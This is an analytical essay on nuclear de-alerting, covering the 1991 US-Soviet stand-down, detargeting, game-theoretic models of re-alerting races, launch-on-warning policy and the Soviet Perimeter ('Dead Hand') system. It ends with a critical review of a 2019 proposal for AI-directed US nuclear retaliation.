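Critics think de-alerting cannot be verified. The Global Zero commission proposed, among other measures, locking missiles so that nobody could launch them within 72 hours, taking target data offline and restricting submarine patrols. In *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, written at the US Air Force's centre for unconventional weapons studies, Deaile and Mauroni (2015) replied that no country would let inspectors into its launch centres or missile submarines to check compliance. This objection is strong for the software and submarine measures but weaker for warheads on land, since American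 and Russian inspectors had examined each other's missiles for years under START.

### The stand-down of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush ordered the largest de-alerting so far, without negotiation or inspectors. He told American strategic bombers to stand down, some of which had waited for decades with nuclear weapons aboard, ready to take off within minutes. Air Force crews moved the weapons into storage. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert. Crews disabled the Minuteman IIs by pinning open their safety switches, and the main steps took only a few days.

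Mikhail Gorbachev replied within about a week. He ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness and confined the rail-mounted missiles to their bases. Both countries also withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons from ships and army units. Bush had avoided talks on those weapons because he thought negotiations "would only perpetuate these systems".

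Advocates take 1991 as proof that leaders can de-alert missiles quickly when they want to. It is less clear whether this holds for missiles a country intends to keep, because the Minuteman II and Poseidon missiles were due for elimination under START I anyway. Karas calls this deactivation, meaning that the owner has decided it can do without the weapon and need not worry about getting it back in time. He thought several de-alerting measures would work well for that purpose.

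The bombers are better evidence. The United States kept them, has left them off alert since, and could load them again within a few days. NATO similarly lengthened the readiness time of its nuclear-capable fighter aircraft in Europe from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002, while leaving bombs in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters. In both cases other forces remained ready, so neither is much evidence about de-alerting a whole arsenal.

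### A delay in name only

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. American crews entered coordinates in the open ocean instead. Britain made a similar agreement with Russia a month later, and China did so with Russia and then the United States. In 2000 all five nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) declared that they had no nuclear weapons aimed at any country.

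The detargeting pledge added almost no time to a launch. Blair and colleagues wrote that commanders could reload the wartime targets within seconds, and that a Russian missile launched without a target would automatically revert to its original one. Strategic Command did not object to detargeting. In a document that Kristensen and McKinzie quote, it called the step "an easy-to-reverse action with significant political potential", with no effect on deterrence or war fighting. The one practical benefit was that an American missile launched by accident would head for the sea.

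More extensive detargeting could meaningfully delay a launch. Blair proposed removing the target data and also deleting the options for prompt launch and massive attack from the war plans. Crews would need many hours to re-target the missiles, and staffs would need days to return to their old procedures. However, other countries would mostly have to trust that these changes had been made.

American officials have also described a change that adds no time to a launch as reduced readiness. In 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry told the NPT's members that the United States had "reduced the alert status of our nuclear arsenal". An official report listed the conversion of all ICBMs to a single warhead among the steps the United States had taken. The Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, published a letter asking the government what it meant. A missile with one warhead launches as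 fast as a missile with three, although it is a less tempting target and its owner may feel less need to hurry.

### Britain and China

Britain made its missile submarines slower to fire while continuing to rely on them. From 1998 it kept one on patrol at a "notice to fire" measured in days, whereas Cold War crews had been ready within minutes. The government could accept the delay because an enemy would have to find the submarine before attacking it. It refused to go further and store the warheads on land, arguing that sending an armed submarine to sea during a crisis could itself cause alarm.

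The notice period depends on orders and crew routine, so Britain can shorten it without outsiders noticing. Despite the notice period, Kristensen and McKinzie counted the patrol's 48 warheads as on alert. It spares the crew a hurried launch, but an adversary can verify little about it.

In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that China had about 240 warheads, none of them on alert, since it stored them apart from the missiles and outside military custody. China did this because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first and for decades accepted that it would retaliate only after an attack, however long retaliation took. India and Pakistan also kept warheads apart from missiles.

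China has since moved towards a faster response. It has built some 300 new missile silos, and the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces describe new warning satellites and preparations for what Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos. That does not prove that the missiles carry warheads in peacetime, but warheads stored far away could not be used in a launch within minutes, so the old practice of storing them separately is poorly suited to the new posture.

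Kristensen and McKinzie attribute China's earlier move to mobile missiles to fear that American submarines could destroy its fixed ones. If the same fear lies behind China's new posture, the readiness of American forces has helped to end one of the longest-standing examples of a force kept slow to launch. China may also simply want the same options as the United States and Russia.

### Votes in New York and missiles on alert

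Since 2007 a group of countries without nuclear weapons (Chile, New Zealand, Nigeria, Sweden and Switzerland, later joined by Malaysia) has put forward a United Nations General Assembly resolution called "Decreasing the Operational Readiness of Nuclear Weapons Systems". According to the EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009), the group's resolution avoids the word "de-alerting" and calls for further practical steps toward taking all nuclear weapons off high alert. India has sponsored a similar text since 1998.

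In 2014, 166 countries voted for the General Assembly resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and resolutions of this kind do not bind them. A working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2015) made the more modest request that the nuclear states report annually on the readiness of their weapons. Even these reports would have given outsiders a baseline for checking claims such as Kerry's.

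The number of warheads on alert has changed little since 2012, when Kristensen and McKinzie estimated it at about 1,940, of which 920 were American and 890 Russian. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that around 2,100 were on alert in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had never restricted how quickly either country could launch its missiles, so its expiry did not by itself put any missile on higher alert. But the expiry removed the legal basis for inspections, which had stopped in 2020. A de-alerting agreement that depended on visits to silos would now need its own inspection system.

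### Why the larger plans failed

The best-known objection to de-alerting is the re-alerting race, but the proposals would have faced several obstacles even without it. One is that US war plans depend on missiles that can launch quickly. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that a force meant only to retaliate doesn't need hundreds of warheads ready within minutes. But the United States also aims for damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's weapons before they are launched, and a missile that takes a day to prepare is no use for that. A president who wanted to de-alert would therefore have to change the war plans first.

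Russia was also reluctant. Its officers denied having any problem controlling their weapons and openly defended launch on warning as the guarantee that they could retaliate. Kristensen and McKinzie found very little debate on the subject in Russia. Blair and colleagues had hoped to overcome this reluctance by having the United States act first, as it did in 1991, but under their plan Washington would have had to give up its most threatening weapons before it knew whether Moscow would respond.

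Treaties seemed to offer a slower and safer route. Karas thought the two sides should start by deactivating the missiles that START II required them to scrap, and negotiate over the rest. Opponents of unilateral steps agreed that Washington should not make concessions it could trade for Russian ones. In 2002, Russia abandoned START II after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. The deactivation Karas had favoured no longer had a legal framework.

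Kristensen and McKinzie tried to avoid this problem by putting the treaty last. Leaders would start with joint assessments and public statements, then de-alert part of the force under executive orders, and write a treaty only after inspectors had gained experience. In the first round of de-alerting, the United States would remove the warheads from two thirds of its Minuteman missiles, and Russia would do the same with all its SS-19s, an old type due for retirement. That would leave 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert, but neither government adopted the proposal.

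Many officials doubted that there was a problem to solve. Deaile and Mauroni repeat the usual defence, that a president can wait and that past false warnings ended safely, and add that no single officer can launch a missile. They also regard de-alerting as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. They have a point about the motive, since Blair counted progress towards total elimination among the benefits of his plan, and Global Zero exists to achieve it. Anyone who believed that the country needed nuclear weapons could therefore see even the safety switch as a step towards giving them up.

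Domestic politics also hindered de-alerting. As a candidate, Barack Obama promised to work with Russia to take weapons off "hair-trigger alert". The promise appeared on the White House website in early 2009 but disappeared within months, and his 2010 nuclear posture review kept the existing alert levels. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US ICBMs Are Superfluous and Increase the Risk of Mistaken Nuclear War* blames the Air Force's interest in its budget, members of Congress who want to keep missile jobs in their states, and contractors competing to build a new missile. The Quincy Institute's *Achieving a Safer U.S. Nuclear Posture* likewise attributes US policy mainly to partisan politics and arms lobbies.

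The jobs and contracts that critics point to explain why Congress protects the missiles themselves, but they do not obviously explain opposition to a switch that would leave every missile, base and crew in place. Yet in successive defence laws, Congress has barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of ICBMs or to cut their number below 400.

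## Would slower missiles make a crisis more dangerous?

The most serious objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. Critics accept that a slow missile is harder to fire by mistake on an ordinary day. But they fear that if two governments both hurried to put their missiles back on alert, the hurry itself could cause a war. The Obama administration gave this reason for keeping existing alert levels in 2010. In a passage that Kristensen and McKinzie quote, its posture review warned of giving an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

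In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former US envoy on nuclear non-proliferation, separates the danger that a leader will choose to use nuclear weapons from the danger that a false alarm or accident will set them off. He thinks supporters and opponents of de-alerting differ mainly over which danger worries them more. De-alerting reduces the risk of a mistake, but the two sides dispute how much it raises the risk of a deliberate attack.

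### The re-alerting race

*De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, describes how a race to get missiles ready would develop. If neither side can fire quickly, each worries that the other could get ready sooner, so both work on faster procedures in peacetime. In a crisis, crews cut corners on safety, and neither government can tell whether the other will stop once its missiles are ready. Whichever side finishes first can fire at an opponent that, for a while, can't fire back. If the slower side's forces are also easy to destroy, the faster side has a reason to attack before the other is ready.

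Ford compares this to the summer of 1914. Germany's war plan depended on reaching certain objectives before Russia finished its slow mobilisation, so once Russia began to mobilise, German leaders thought they could not wait. The comparison holds only if the faster side expects to gain by striking. For that, a nuclear attacker would have to believe it could destroy nearly every weapon the other side might use to retaliate.

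Supporters of de-alerting reply that present forces already invite a race, because each country keeps only part of its arsenal on alert. In a severe crisis the United States would send more submarines to sea, load its bombers and scatter them among other airfields. Russia would move truck-mounted missiles into the forests. Kristensen and McKinzie point out that satellites would detect much of this and that either government could read it as preparation for an attack. They call the re-alerting race a "straw man". Blair argues that today's forces are the ones prone to "break-neck re-alerting".

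This reply proves less than claimed. A government that falls behind today still has hundreds of warheads it can fire within minutes, so its opponent gains little from being ahead. But if every weapon were slow to launch, the government that fell behind might have nothing ready to fire. Ford notes that Blair himself once wrote that forces already on alert would provide "ballast" in a crisis.

Submarines at sea can provide the same stability even if their missiles take longer to launch. A crew that needs a day to prepare its missiles can still retaliate, because an enemy can't find the submarine in that time. Kristensen and McKinzie cite a 2012 Pentagon report to Congress, which concluded that even a much larger Russian arsenal would have "little to no effect" on the US ability to retaliate, mainly because of these submarines. The argument is weaker for Russia, which has relied more on missiles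 in silos, in garages and on submarines at the pier.

Planners can also make some weapons slower to launch than others. In *What Are Nuclear Weapons For?*, Drell and Goodby (2008) sorted US weapons by how fast a crisis might build. Under their plan, three submarines would stay on station with 96 warheads each. Other submarines, in transit or in port between patrols, would form a reserve for a rapidly building crisis. A slower reserve, for a gradual confrontation, would include 50 to 100 Minuteman missiles without warheads and 20 to 25 unarmed bombers. A president who was late to ready the reserves would still have the 288 warheads on station at sea.

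Some Russian specialists agree that lowering alert levels need not make crises less stable. Kristensen reports in *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations* that Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served at a Russian General Staff research centre, reached this conclusion with American co-authors in 2010.

Experience offers little evidence either way. In 1989 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that loading nuclear weapons onto ships in a time of tension "could send an unintended and possibly exaggerated signal". Two years later the Navy took those weapons ashore. No race to reload them followed, but the US government never faced a crisis in which it wanted them back on board.

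Crises between India and Pakistan come closer to testing whether slower missiles add danger. In Arms Control Wonk's *De-alerting and De-legitimization* (2011), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that both countries kept warheads apart from missiles. In crises, they changed the readiness of their forces to show resolve and to draw in American mediators. Krepon thought each side knew what to look for but warned that people could misread the moves. These crises ended without nuclear war, but both governments used re-alerting as a threat, which is part of what critics fear.

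Kristensen and McKinzie also found that almost none of the studies warning of a race had analysed how one would unfold. As far as they could tell, any such analysis was secret.

### A two-player game

A simple game shows where the camps disagree. Suppose two countries with de-alerted forces enter a crisis. Without knowing what the other will do, each must choose whether to keep its forces de-alerted or re-alert them. The numbers are only illustrative, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

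| Choices | Payoffs if forces are vulnerable | Payoffs if forces are survivable |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay slow | 4 each | 4 each |
| Only one re-alerts | 5 for the one that re-alerts, 0 for the other | 3 for the one that re-alerts, 1 for the other |
| Both re-alert | 2 each | 2 each |

If forces are vulnerable, each country does better by re-alerting, no matter what the other does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 4 if the other stays slow, and 2 instead of 0 if the other re-alerts. So both re-alert and end up with 2, although both would have gotten 4 by staying slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

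If forces are survivable, a country that re-alerts alone gets only 3, because its opponent can still retaliate and the crisis has become worse. A country that expects the other to stay slow will therefore stay slow too. A country that expects the other to re-alert will re-alert, since 2 is better than 1. Both outcomes are stable, and expectations decide between them. Let *q* be the probability that the other country stays slow. Staying slow is the better choice when

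4*q* + (1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is greater than one half. Survivable forces therefore do not rule out a race, but they let two countries avoid one if each thinks the other is more likely than not to stay slow.

Kristensen and McKinzie doubt that any country could win a race to put its missiles back on alert. They imagine two countries with ten silo-based missiles each and ten warheads per missile. Even if an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile, its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases, at least one missile survives, with enough warheads to hit ten cities. They also estimate that if all forces had been off alert in 2012, about 37 Russian or 88 American silo-based warheads would have survived a surprise attack. Thirty-seven warheads landing on American cities could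 have caused more than 115 million casualties.

The 40 per cent figure assumes that each missile's chance of surviving is independent of the others'. Retaliation also requires someone who can still give the order to fire, so an attack that destroyed the command system could leave all the surviving missiles useless. Leaders also compare the risk of attacking with the risk of waiting. Ford gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders knew how dangerous it was to attack the United States but were certain that economic strangulation would defeat them if they did not. In the game, a leader who thinks war is about to start no longer values staying slow at 4.

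### What verification changes

Verification gives a country a chance to catch up with an opponent that re-alerts first. Suppose forces are vulnerable, but each country has a probability *d* of noticing the other's preparations in time to match them, which leaves both with a payoff of 2. Re-alerting first then has an average payoff of 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*). When *d* is above one third, this is less than the 4 each gets if both stay slow, so staying slow can be stable even with vulnerable forces.

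Better detection also reduces the trust each side needs. If *d* is 50 per cent, a country should stay slow only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If *d* is 90 per cent, a likelihood of about 11 per cent is enough. Detection has to come before the other side has finished.

Ford argues that good and poor monitoring both create risks. The faster and more reliable the monitoring, the sooner each side learns that the other has begun returning its missiles to alert, and the sooner it has reason to do the same. If monitoring is poor, neither side trusts the other and both are tempted to cheat. Ted Warner, a Pentagon official, made a similar argument to Congress in 1999, saying that many de-alerting measures could not be verified and that those that could, such as removing warheads, would be highly destabilising to reverse in a crisis.

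Monitors could also mistake a maintenance crew at a silo for a re-alerting crew, and both countries might then re-alert for nothing. Verification adds a second warning system with its own false alarms. These would be less dangerous than false alarms of a missile attack, because a government would have hours or days to ask for an explanation, and its mistaken response would be to prepare missiles, not fire them. Bailey and Barish doubt that inspectors could provide that explanation. They argue that in a crisis the host country would probably see the inspectors as "enemy agents" and restrict their access, which would make matters worse.

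The game has only two players, while Washington and Moscow would each be watching China as well. It assumes that both sides re-alert equally fast and choose only once, although a real government could prepare a few missiles and see what happened. It also leaves out false warnings of attack, which are the main reason for de-alerting. So it can compare the outcomes of a crisis, but it can't show whether de-alerting is worthwhile overall.

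### Hidden missiles and stored warheads

A country could also gain an advantage by secretly keeping some of its missiles ready to fire. Bailey and Barish argue that inspectors could not be sure that a country had no spare warheads. In Ford's worst case, both countries secretly keep missiles ready and each believes the other has none. One attacks because it thinks it is safe, and the other immediately fires its hidden missiles.

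Kristensen and McKinzie reply that no state could secretly prepare a force large enough to disarm another. This depends on how many targets the attacker must hit. They estimate that Russia would have needed 943 warheads to attack US nuclear forces in 2012, more than the 893 it had on alert, and it could hardly have hidden preparations on that scale. But a handful of hidden missiles might be enough against a few central depots, the case that worried Blair. Cheating is therefore a strong objection to central storage but a weak one to opening safety switches in hundreds of silos.

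Deaile and Mauroni also write that an attacker would need more than 500 weapons to destroy 450 silos and 45 launch centres, but could concentrate on three bomber bases and two submarine bases if missiles were offline and submarines had no warheads fitted. This holds for the deepest forms of de-alerting. But a missile with its safety switch open still sits in its silo with a warhead on top, so an attacker who ignored it might face a working missile within hours.

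Stored warheads have other weaknesses. A submarine that has to collect its warheads from a port or a supply ship risks being found when it most needs to stay hidden. Ford adds that the refitting process must be able to survive an attack, and reports a Russian view that an enemy could strike the stores with conventional weapons. Spreading the warheads among many stores makes them harder to destroy but, according to Bailey and Barish, much harder to guard against theft. Krepon described the same trade-off in Pakistan, where central storage protected warheads from attackers inside the country but made them easier for India to target. Blair's plan avoids much of this problem by keeping warheads in silos and launch tubes next to their missiles.

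### Does deterrence need speed?

Critics also argue that a threat deters less if it takes longer to carry out. Bailey and Barish say de-alerting would make nuclear weapons "virtually unusable". Deaile and Mauroni think ready missiles make leaders consider each escalatory step more carefully. They also warn against depending on submarines alone, in case an adversary finds a way to track them.

Supporters answer that a strike launched a day later is still retaliation. The strategist Herman Kahn doubted that a threat of instant retaliation was credible, since an enemy might not believe that a president would fire in response to what could be an error. Ford quotes Kahn's remark that in such schemes "the buttons are not really connected".

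Bailey and Barish also expect that the United States would hesitate to re-alert, knowing that this would look provocative, and so would enter a crisis with a weakened deterrent. This is hard to reconcile with their warning of a race, because a government can't both rush and hesitate. Planners can't know in advance which mistake a president would make, but submarines at sea would limit the damage from either.

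Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that the ICBM gives a president more time "because it is prompt". James Cartwright and his colleagues at Global Zero argued in the same month that forces on alert "impose a severe constraint on presidential deliberation". Payne's argument applies before any warning, when a president with prompt missiles can put off decisions about them. Global Zero's applies after a warning, when the same missiles may be lost unless they are launched within minutes.

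### Effective decision time

Ford built his main argument on this difference. In *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time* (2010), he says the two sides are "talking about different relevant time horizons". Supporters of de-alerting count the minutes between a warning and the last chance to launch. In *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* (2011), Ford also counts the earlier days or weeks of a crisis, up to the point where a government thinks it must take a step that will frighten its opponent. His effective decision time includes both periods, and he argues that de-alerting shortens the earlier one.

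Suppose a government fears that war could begin in ten days and wants its missiles ready by then. If they can launch within minutes, it can negotiate for all ten days without preparing them. If re-alerting takes three days, it must start by day seven. If re-alerting takes two weeks, it is already four days late and will want to start today. The longer re-alerting takes, the earlier the government must begin. Nobody knows when war will come, so a nervous government will start early, much as traders may rush to sell before an exchange suspends trading.

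The British government used similar reasoning when it refused to store its submarines' warheads ashore. It said doing so could force a government into "earlier and hastier decision making". It did accept a period of notice to fire for submarines at sea, but this creates less pressure because a crew can shorten it unseen. Ford's problem is therefore worst when preparations are visible and leaders think they can't postpone them.

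Kristensen and McKinzie prefer a re-alerting race that takes three months to one that takes three hours, because leaders would have time to think. They are surely right once a race has begun. But preparations that take three months also have to begin much sooner, possibly before there is much of a crisis to negotiate about. The longer delay is therefore better only if leaders don't feel obliged to start re-alerting.

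Leaders can still alarm each other when some of their forces are always ready. In October 1973 the United States raised its nuclear alert after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suggested that he might intervene alone in the war between Egypt and Israel. Ford regards this alert as a deliberate signal. He argues that a government with some forces always ready has less need to raise its alert level except to send a signal. But the other side can't easily tell whether an alert is a signal or preparation for war.

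### Staying ready but ruling out launch on warning

A government could keep its missiles ready but forbid their launch until nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack. Because the missiles would already be on alert, there would be no race to re-alert them and no vulnerable depots. The president could still retaliate promptly once the attack was certain.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) distinguishes a mistaken launch, which a president orders because of a false warning, from an unauthorised launch by insiders or hackers and an accidental launch caused by a system error. A ban on launch on warning would prevent only the first, provided the president obeyed it. A physical delay would also help against the other two, because crews would have time to notice and stop them.

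The president could also cancel the rule during an alarm, when it mattered most. Russian officers would see the same missiles at the same readiness and have little reason to relax their own procedures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on catastrophic risks, wants to end both the launch-on-warning option and the alert, arguing that the only reason to keep the missiles on alert is to preserve that option. If so, a government that gave up the option would struggle to justify keeping them on alert.

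Opponents of a ban think it would weaken deterrence. According to Ford, US officials have refused to rule out launch on warning because they believe the uncertainty complicates Russian planning. Senator William Fulbright once argued that a promise to launch immediately would deter better than missile defences. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that such a promise would "increase the nightmare possibility of nuclear war by mistake".

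A ban on launching on warning is also dangerous if the command system can't survive an attack, because a president who waited might be unable to retaliate. Blair argued that both superpowers were in this position during the Cold War and that it pushed them towards launching on warning, whatever their official policies. Ford accepts that the problem may be real. He would keep the option to launch on warning but remove the reasons for using it, chiefly by making command links and forces more likely to survive. Automating retaliation is another way to reassure leaders who wait, but it has its own dangers.

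Ford also favours missile defences. A leader who saw a single missile approaching, as Russian officers thought they did in 1995, could try to shoot it down before considering a launch. He concedes that a country with very good defences might be tempted to attack first. He thought command posts might survive the smaller attacks that had become possible as arsenals shrank. The US war plan reportedly listed about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 and 2,500 targets in 1995. When he wrote, New START was about to cap deployed warheads. The treaty has since expired, and no agreement now limits how many warheads an attacker could aim at those posts.

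Ford's approach would give a president better reasons to wait but leave the deadline and the option unchanged. A ban would add a rule that advisers could cite, and de-alerting is the only one of the three that would remove the option.

### When a delay adds usable time

A delay adds usable time if leaders can leave it in place during a crisis. To do that, they must believe that enough weapons would survive an attack while the rest were slow, and that someone could still give the order to fire. Their opponent must believe the same about its own forces, because a frightened opponent may put its forces back on alert first.

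Undoing the delay should take long enough for the other side to notice and respond, and should take a similar time in both countries. Ford cites a Russian view that combining equal times with proper inspection is "an almost insoluble task". Any missiles that a country could hide must be too few to disable the other side. Crews also need to practise re-alerting, or they will do it badly in a crisis. Governments would have to announce these exercises so that nobody mistook them for real re-alerting.

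American submarines on patrol come close to meeting these conditions. A submarine that needs 18 hours to prepare its missiles is as hard to find as one that needs 15 minutes, so a president could leave the delay in place throughout a crisis, provided that orders could still reach the submarine. A Russian submarine at the pier, by contrast, relies on firing quickly. If Russia added a delay there, its leaders would have reason to remove it at the first sign of a crisis, and the extra time would be gone before any warning arrived.

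## Perimeter and the idea of automated retaliation

Governments can also give leaders more time without slowing any weapon. If leaders are sure their country will retaliate even after an attack has killed them, they have less reason to fire on a warning that may be false. Survivable forces provide part of that assurance, but somebody still has to order them to fire. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, to make sure the order would get through.

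In the earlier formula, assured retaliation reduces *L*, the extra loss from waiting. If it cuts *L* to a tenth, the odds of a real attack needed to justify firing rise from 100:1 to 1,000:1. Two independent alarms in a crisis, which gave odds of about 980:1, would then no longer be enough.

### Fear of decapitation

In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), a political website, the journalist David Hoffman traced Perimeter to the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order a response. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official, said in an interview for the Pentagon that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*).

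The normal launch procedure depended heavily on those leaders. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Russian arsenal, the supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal, which required radar confirmation. This requirement guarded against a mistaken launch. But if missiles hit Moscow before the supreme commander acted, nobody who could order retaliation might be left.

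### How Perimeter works

The chapter and Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, together describe the following sequence:

1. In a crisis, or at the first signs of an attack, the supreme commander activates the system and gives advance permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions.
3. If they register an explosion, equipment tests whether the command post still has a working link to the leadership. If it does, the leaders keep the decision.
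4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. If the officers order a launch, command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields. For 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons.

Soviet crews tested the rockets on 13 November 1984. They launched one missile from Kapustin Yar, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded the launch, but it seemed unexceptional at the time, according to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009). Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that Perimeter entered service in 1985 with three officers on duty.

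### Was there a person in the chain?

The command rockets are the best documented part of the system. Published sources name the missile types that engineers converted into them, and other countries could observe the test flights. Much less is certain about the sensors and the officers. According to the book chapter, there is "almost no information" about Russian command and control. Its main sources are Blair, the advocate of de-alerting, and Valery Yarynich, the retired colonel who later argued for lower alert levels.

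Former Soviet officials contradict each other on whether the rockets could launch without a human decision. General Andrian Danilevich said the military had explored a trigger that would fire them when sensors detected a nuclear strike, but had found it "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped the work. According to Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, several others said the military had deployed the trigger and would switch it on only in a crisis. One of them was General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. He told Hines and colleagues in 1992 that there was "no need for anyone to push a button".

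Most of the other evidence suggests that a launch required a human decision. In the original plan, the rockets would have launched automatically if the activated command post received no order to stop within a set time. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, planners rejected this because they might not be able to stop the process once it had begun. Yarynich visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, and an essay about him in West Hawaii Today (2012) describes a handful of duty officers who might have to decide whether to launch. Korobushin's account is less likely, though his former job makes it hard to dismiss.

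Even if officers made the decision, they might have been the last people involved, because missiles in silos could launch on the rockets' signal without any action by their own crews. The officers would have had little information beyond the sensor readings and a dead communication line. But they could have tried another channel or waited longer, which a simple automatic trigger would not do.

### Did it give Soviet leaders more time?

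Without Perimeter, a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning had to fire or risk never being able to. Perimeter let the leader activate the system and wait instead. The officers could retaliate if the warning was true, but would have no reason to launch if it was false, because no explosions would follow. The original plan was meant to do this, guaranteeing retaliation while leaving time to cancel after a false alarm. Perimeter also relied on better evidence than a warning system could offer, because its sensors responded to explosions that had already happened.

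Burr and Savranskaya provide some support for this view. In the 1960s, Soviet military leaders wanted to be able to strike first because they thought retaliation would be nearly impossible after an American attack. Later in the decade, political leaders insisted on making retaliation possible, with stronger silos and better command systems, including command rockets.

But the armed forces kept preparing to launch on warning. Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could fire as soon as it detected enemy launches. By his figures, radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. If leaders then took ten minutes to decide, the order would reach the launch sites 13 seconds later, and the missiles would be ready 60 seconds after that. The missiles would leave their silos nearly three minutes before the first warheads landed.

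Planners had a reason to want both options. Perimeter dealt with the risk that nobody would be alive to give the order, but it could send orders only to missiles that had survived. A leader who waited might still lose much of the force.

A more recent Russian statement also suggests that assured retaliation has limits. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Russia would have to switch from retaliation to pre-emptive attack if the United States deployed missiles in Europe. The Interfax report of his remarks, carried in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, also says that Russia has modernised Perimeter, but Yesin evidently did not think the system would give Russian leaders enough reason to wait.

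### Secrecy, false triggers and loss of control

Yarynich called keeping Perimeter secret "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters only an adversary who knows about it. A secret system could still reassure Soviet leaders and make them less hasty, but it could not discourage Washington from planning a decapitation strike, the danger that had led Moscow to build it.

False triggering is a more serious problem. When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off, he said it was switched off except in a crisis. That would shorten the period of danger, but officials had to decide what counted as a crisis. Kataev said his department had regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. If leaders had applied that standard to Perimeter, it might have stayed on for years, though there is no evidence that it did.

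Requiring a dead link as well as explosions protects against an error in either test, provided the errors have separate causes. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could meet both conditions. The duty officers would then have to work out whether the country was under attack without being able to ask anyone in Moscow.

In the rejected automatic version, a broken communication line could also have caused a launch by blocking the order to stop, whereas in an ordinary command system it prevents one. A leader who had activated the system and then learned that the alarm was false would have had to get a message through before time ran out. Putting officers in the bunker reduced this danger, although a leader who was alive but cut off still could not tell them not to launch.

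### A "dead hand" for the United States

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shrinking the decision window so much that a president might be unable to respond in time. They proposed that the president choose in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

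Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, while the American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. It would automate launch on warning, so a false alarm like those in 1979 and 1980 could lead directly to a launch. The president would have plenty of time to think beforehand, but only about hypothetical attacks.

The premise that leaders will have less time to decide is partly right. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), which rejects delegating launch decisions, agrees that hypersonic gliders could cut the decision window to less than ten minutes. The gliders can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer than ballistic missiles before anyone detects them, though they fly little faster.

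Lowther and McGiffin's most alarming figure, a RAND engineer's statement that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact, is weaker evidence. At Mach 5, the speed they give, a missile covers only about 350 miles in that time. It could threaten Washington from a ship or submarine offshore, but could not cross an ocean. The six-minute deadline is also not new, since Reagan described one in his memoirs.

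They also considered three other options: building forces better able to survive a first strike, adopting a policy of pre-emptive attack, and placing new weapons near adversaries' borders to put them under the same time pressure and push them to negotiate. They objected that the first option would mean accepting many American deaths before responding. But a faster response would not stop missiles already in flight. It could save American weapons, hit enemy missiles still on the ground or deter the attack. Better protected forces could also deter an attack.

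The reaction was mostly hostile. Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019) argued that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue". Lowther and McGiffin had been more tentative than these headlines suggest, calling AI "no panacea" and noting that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns the board game Go.

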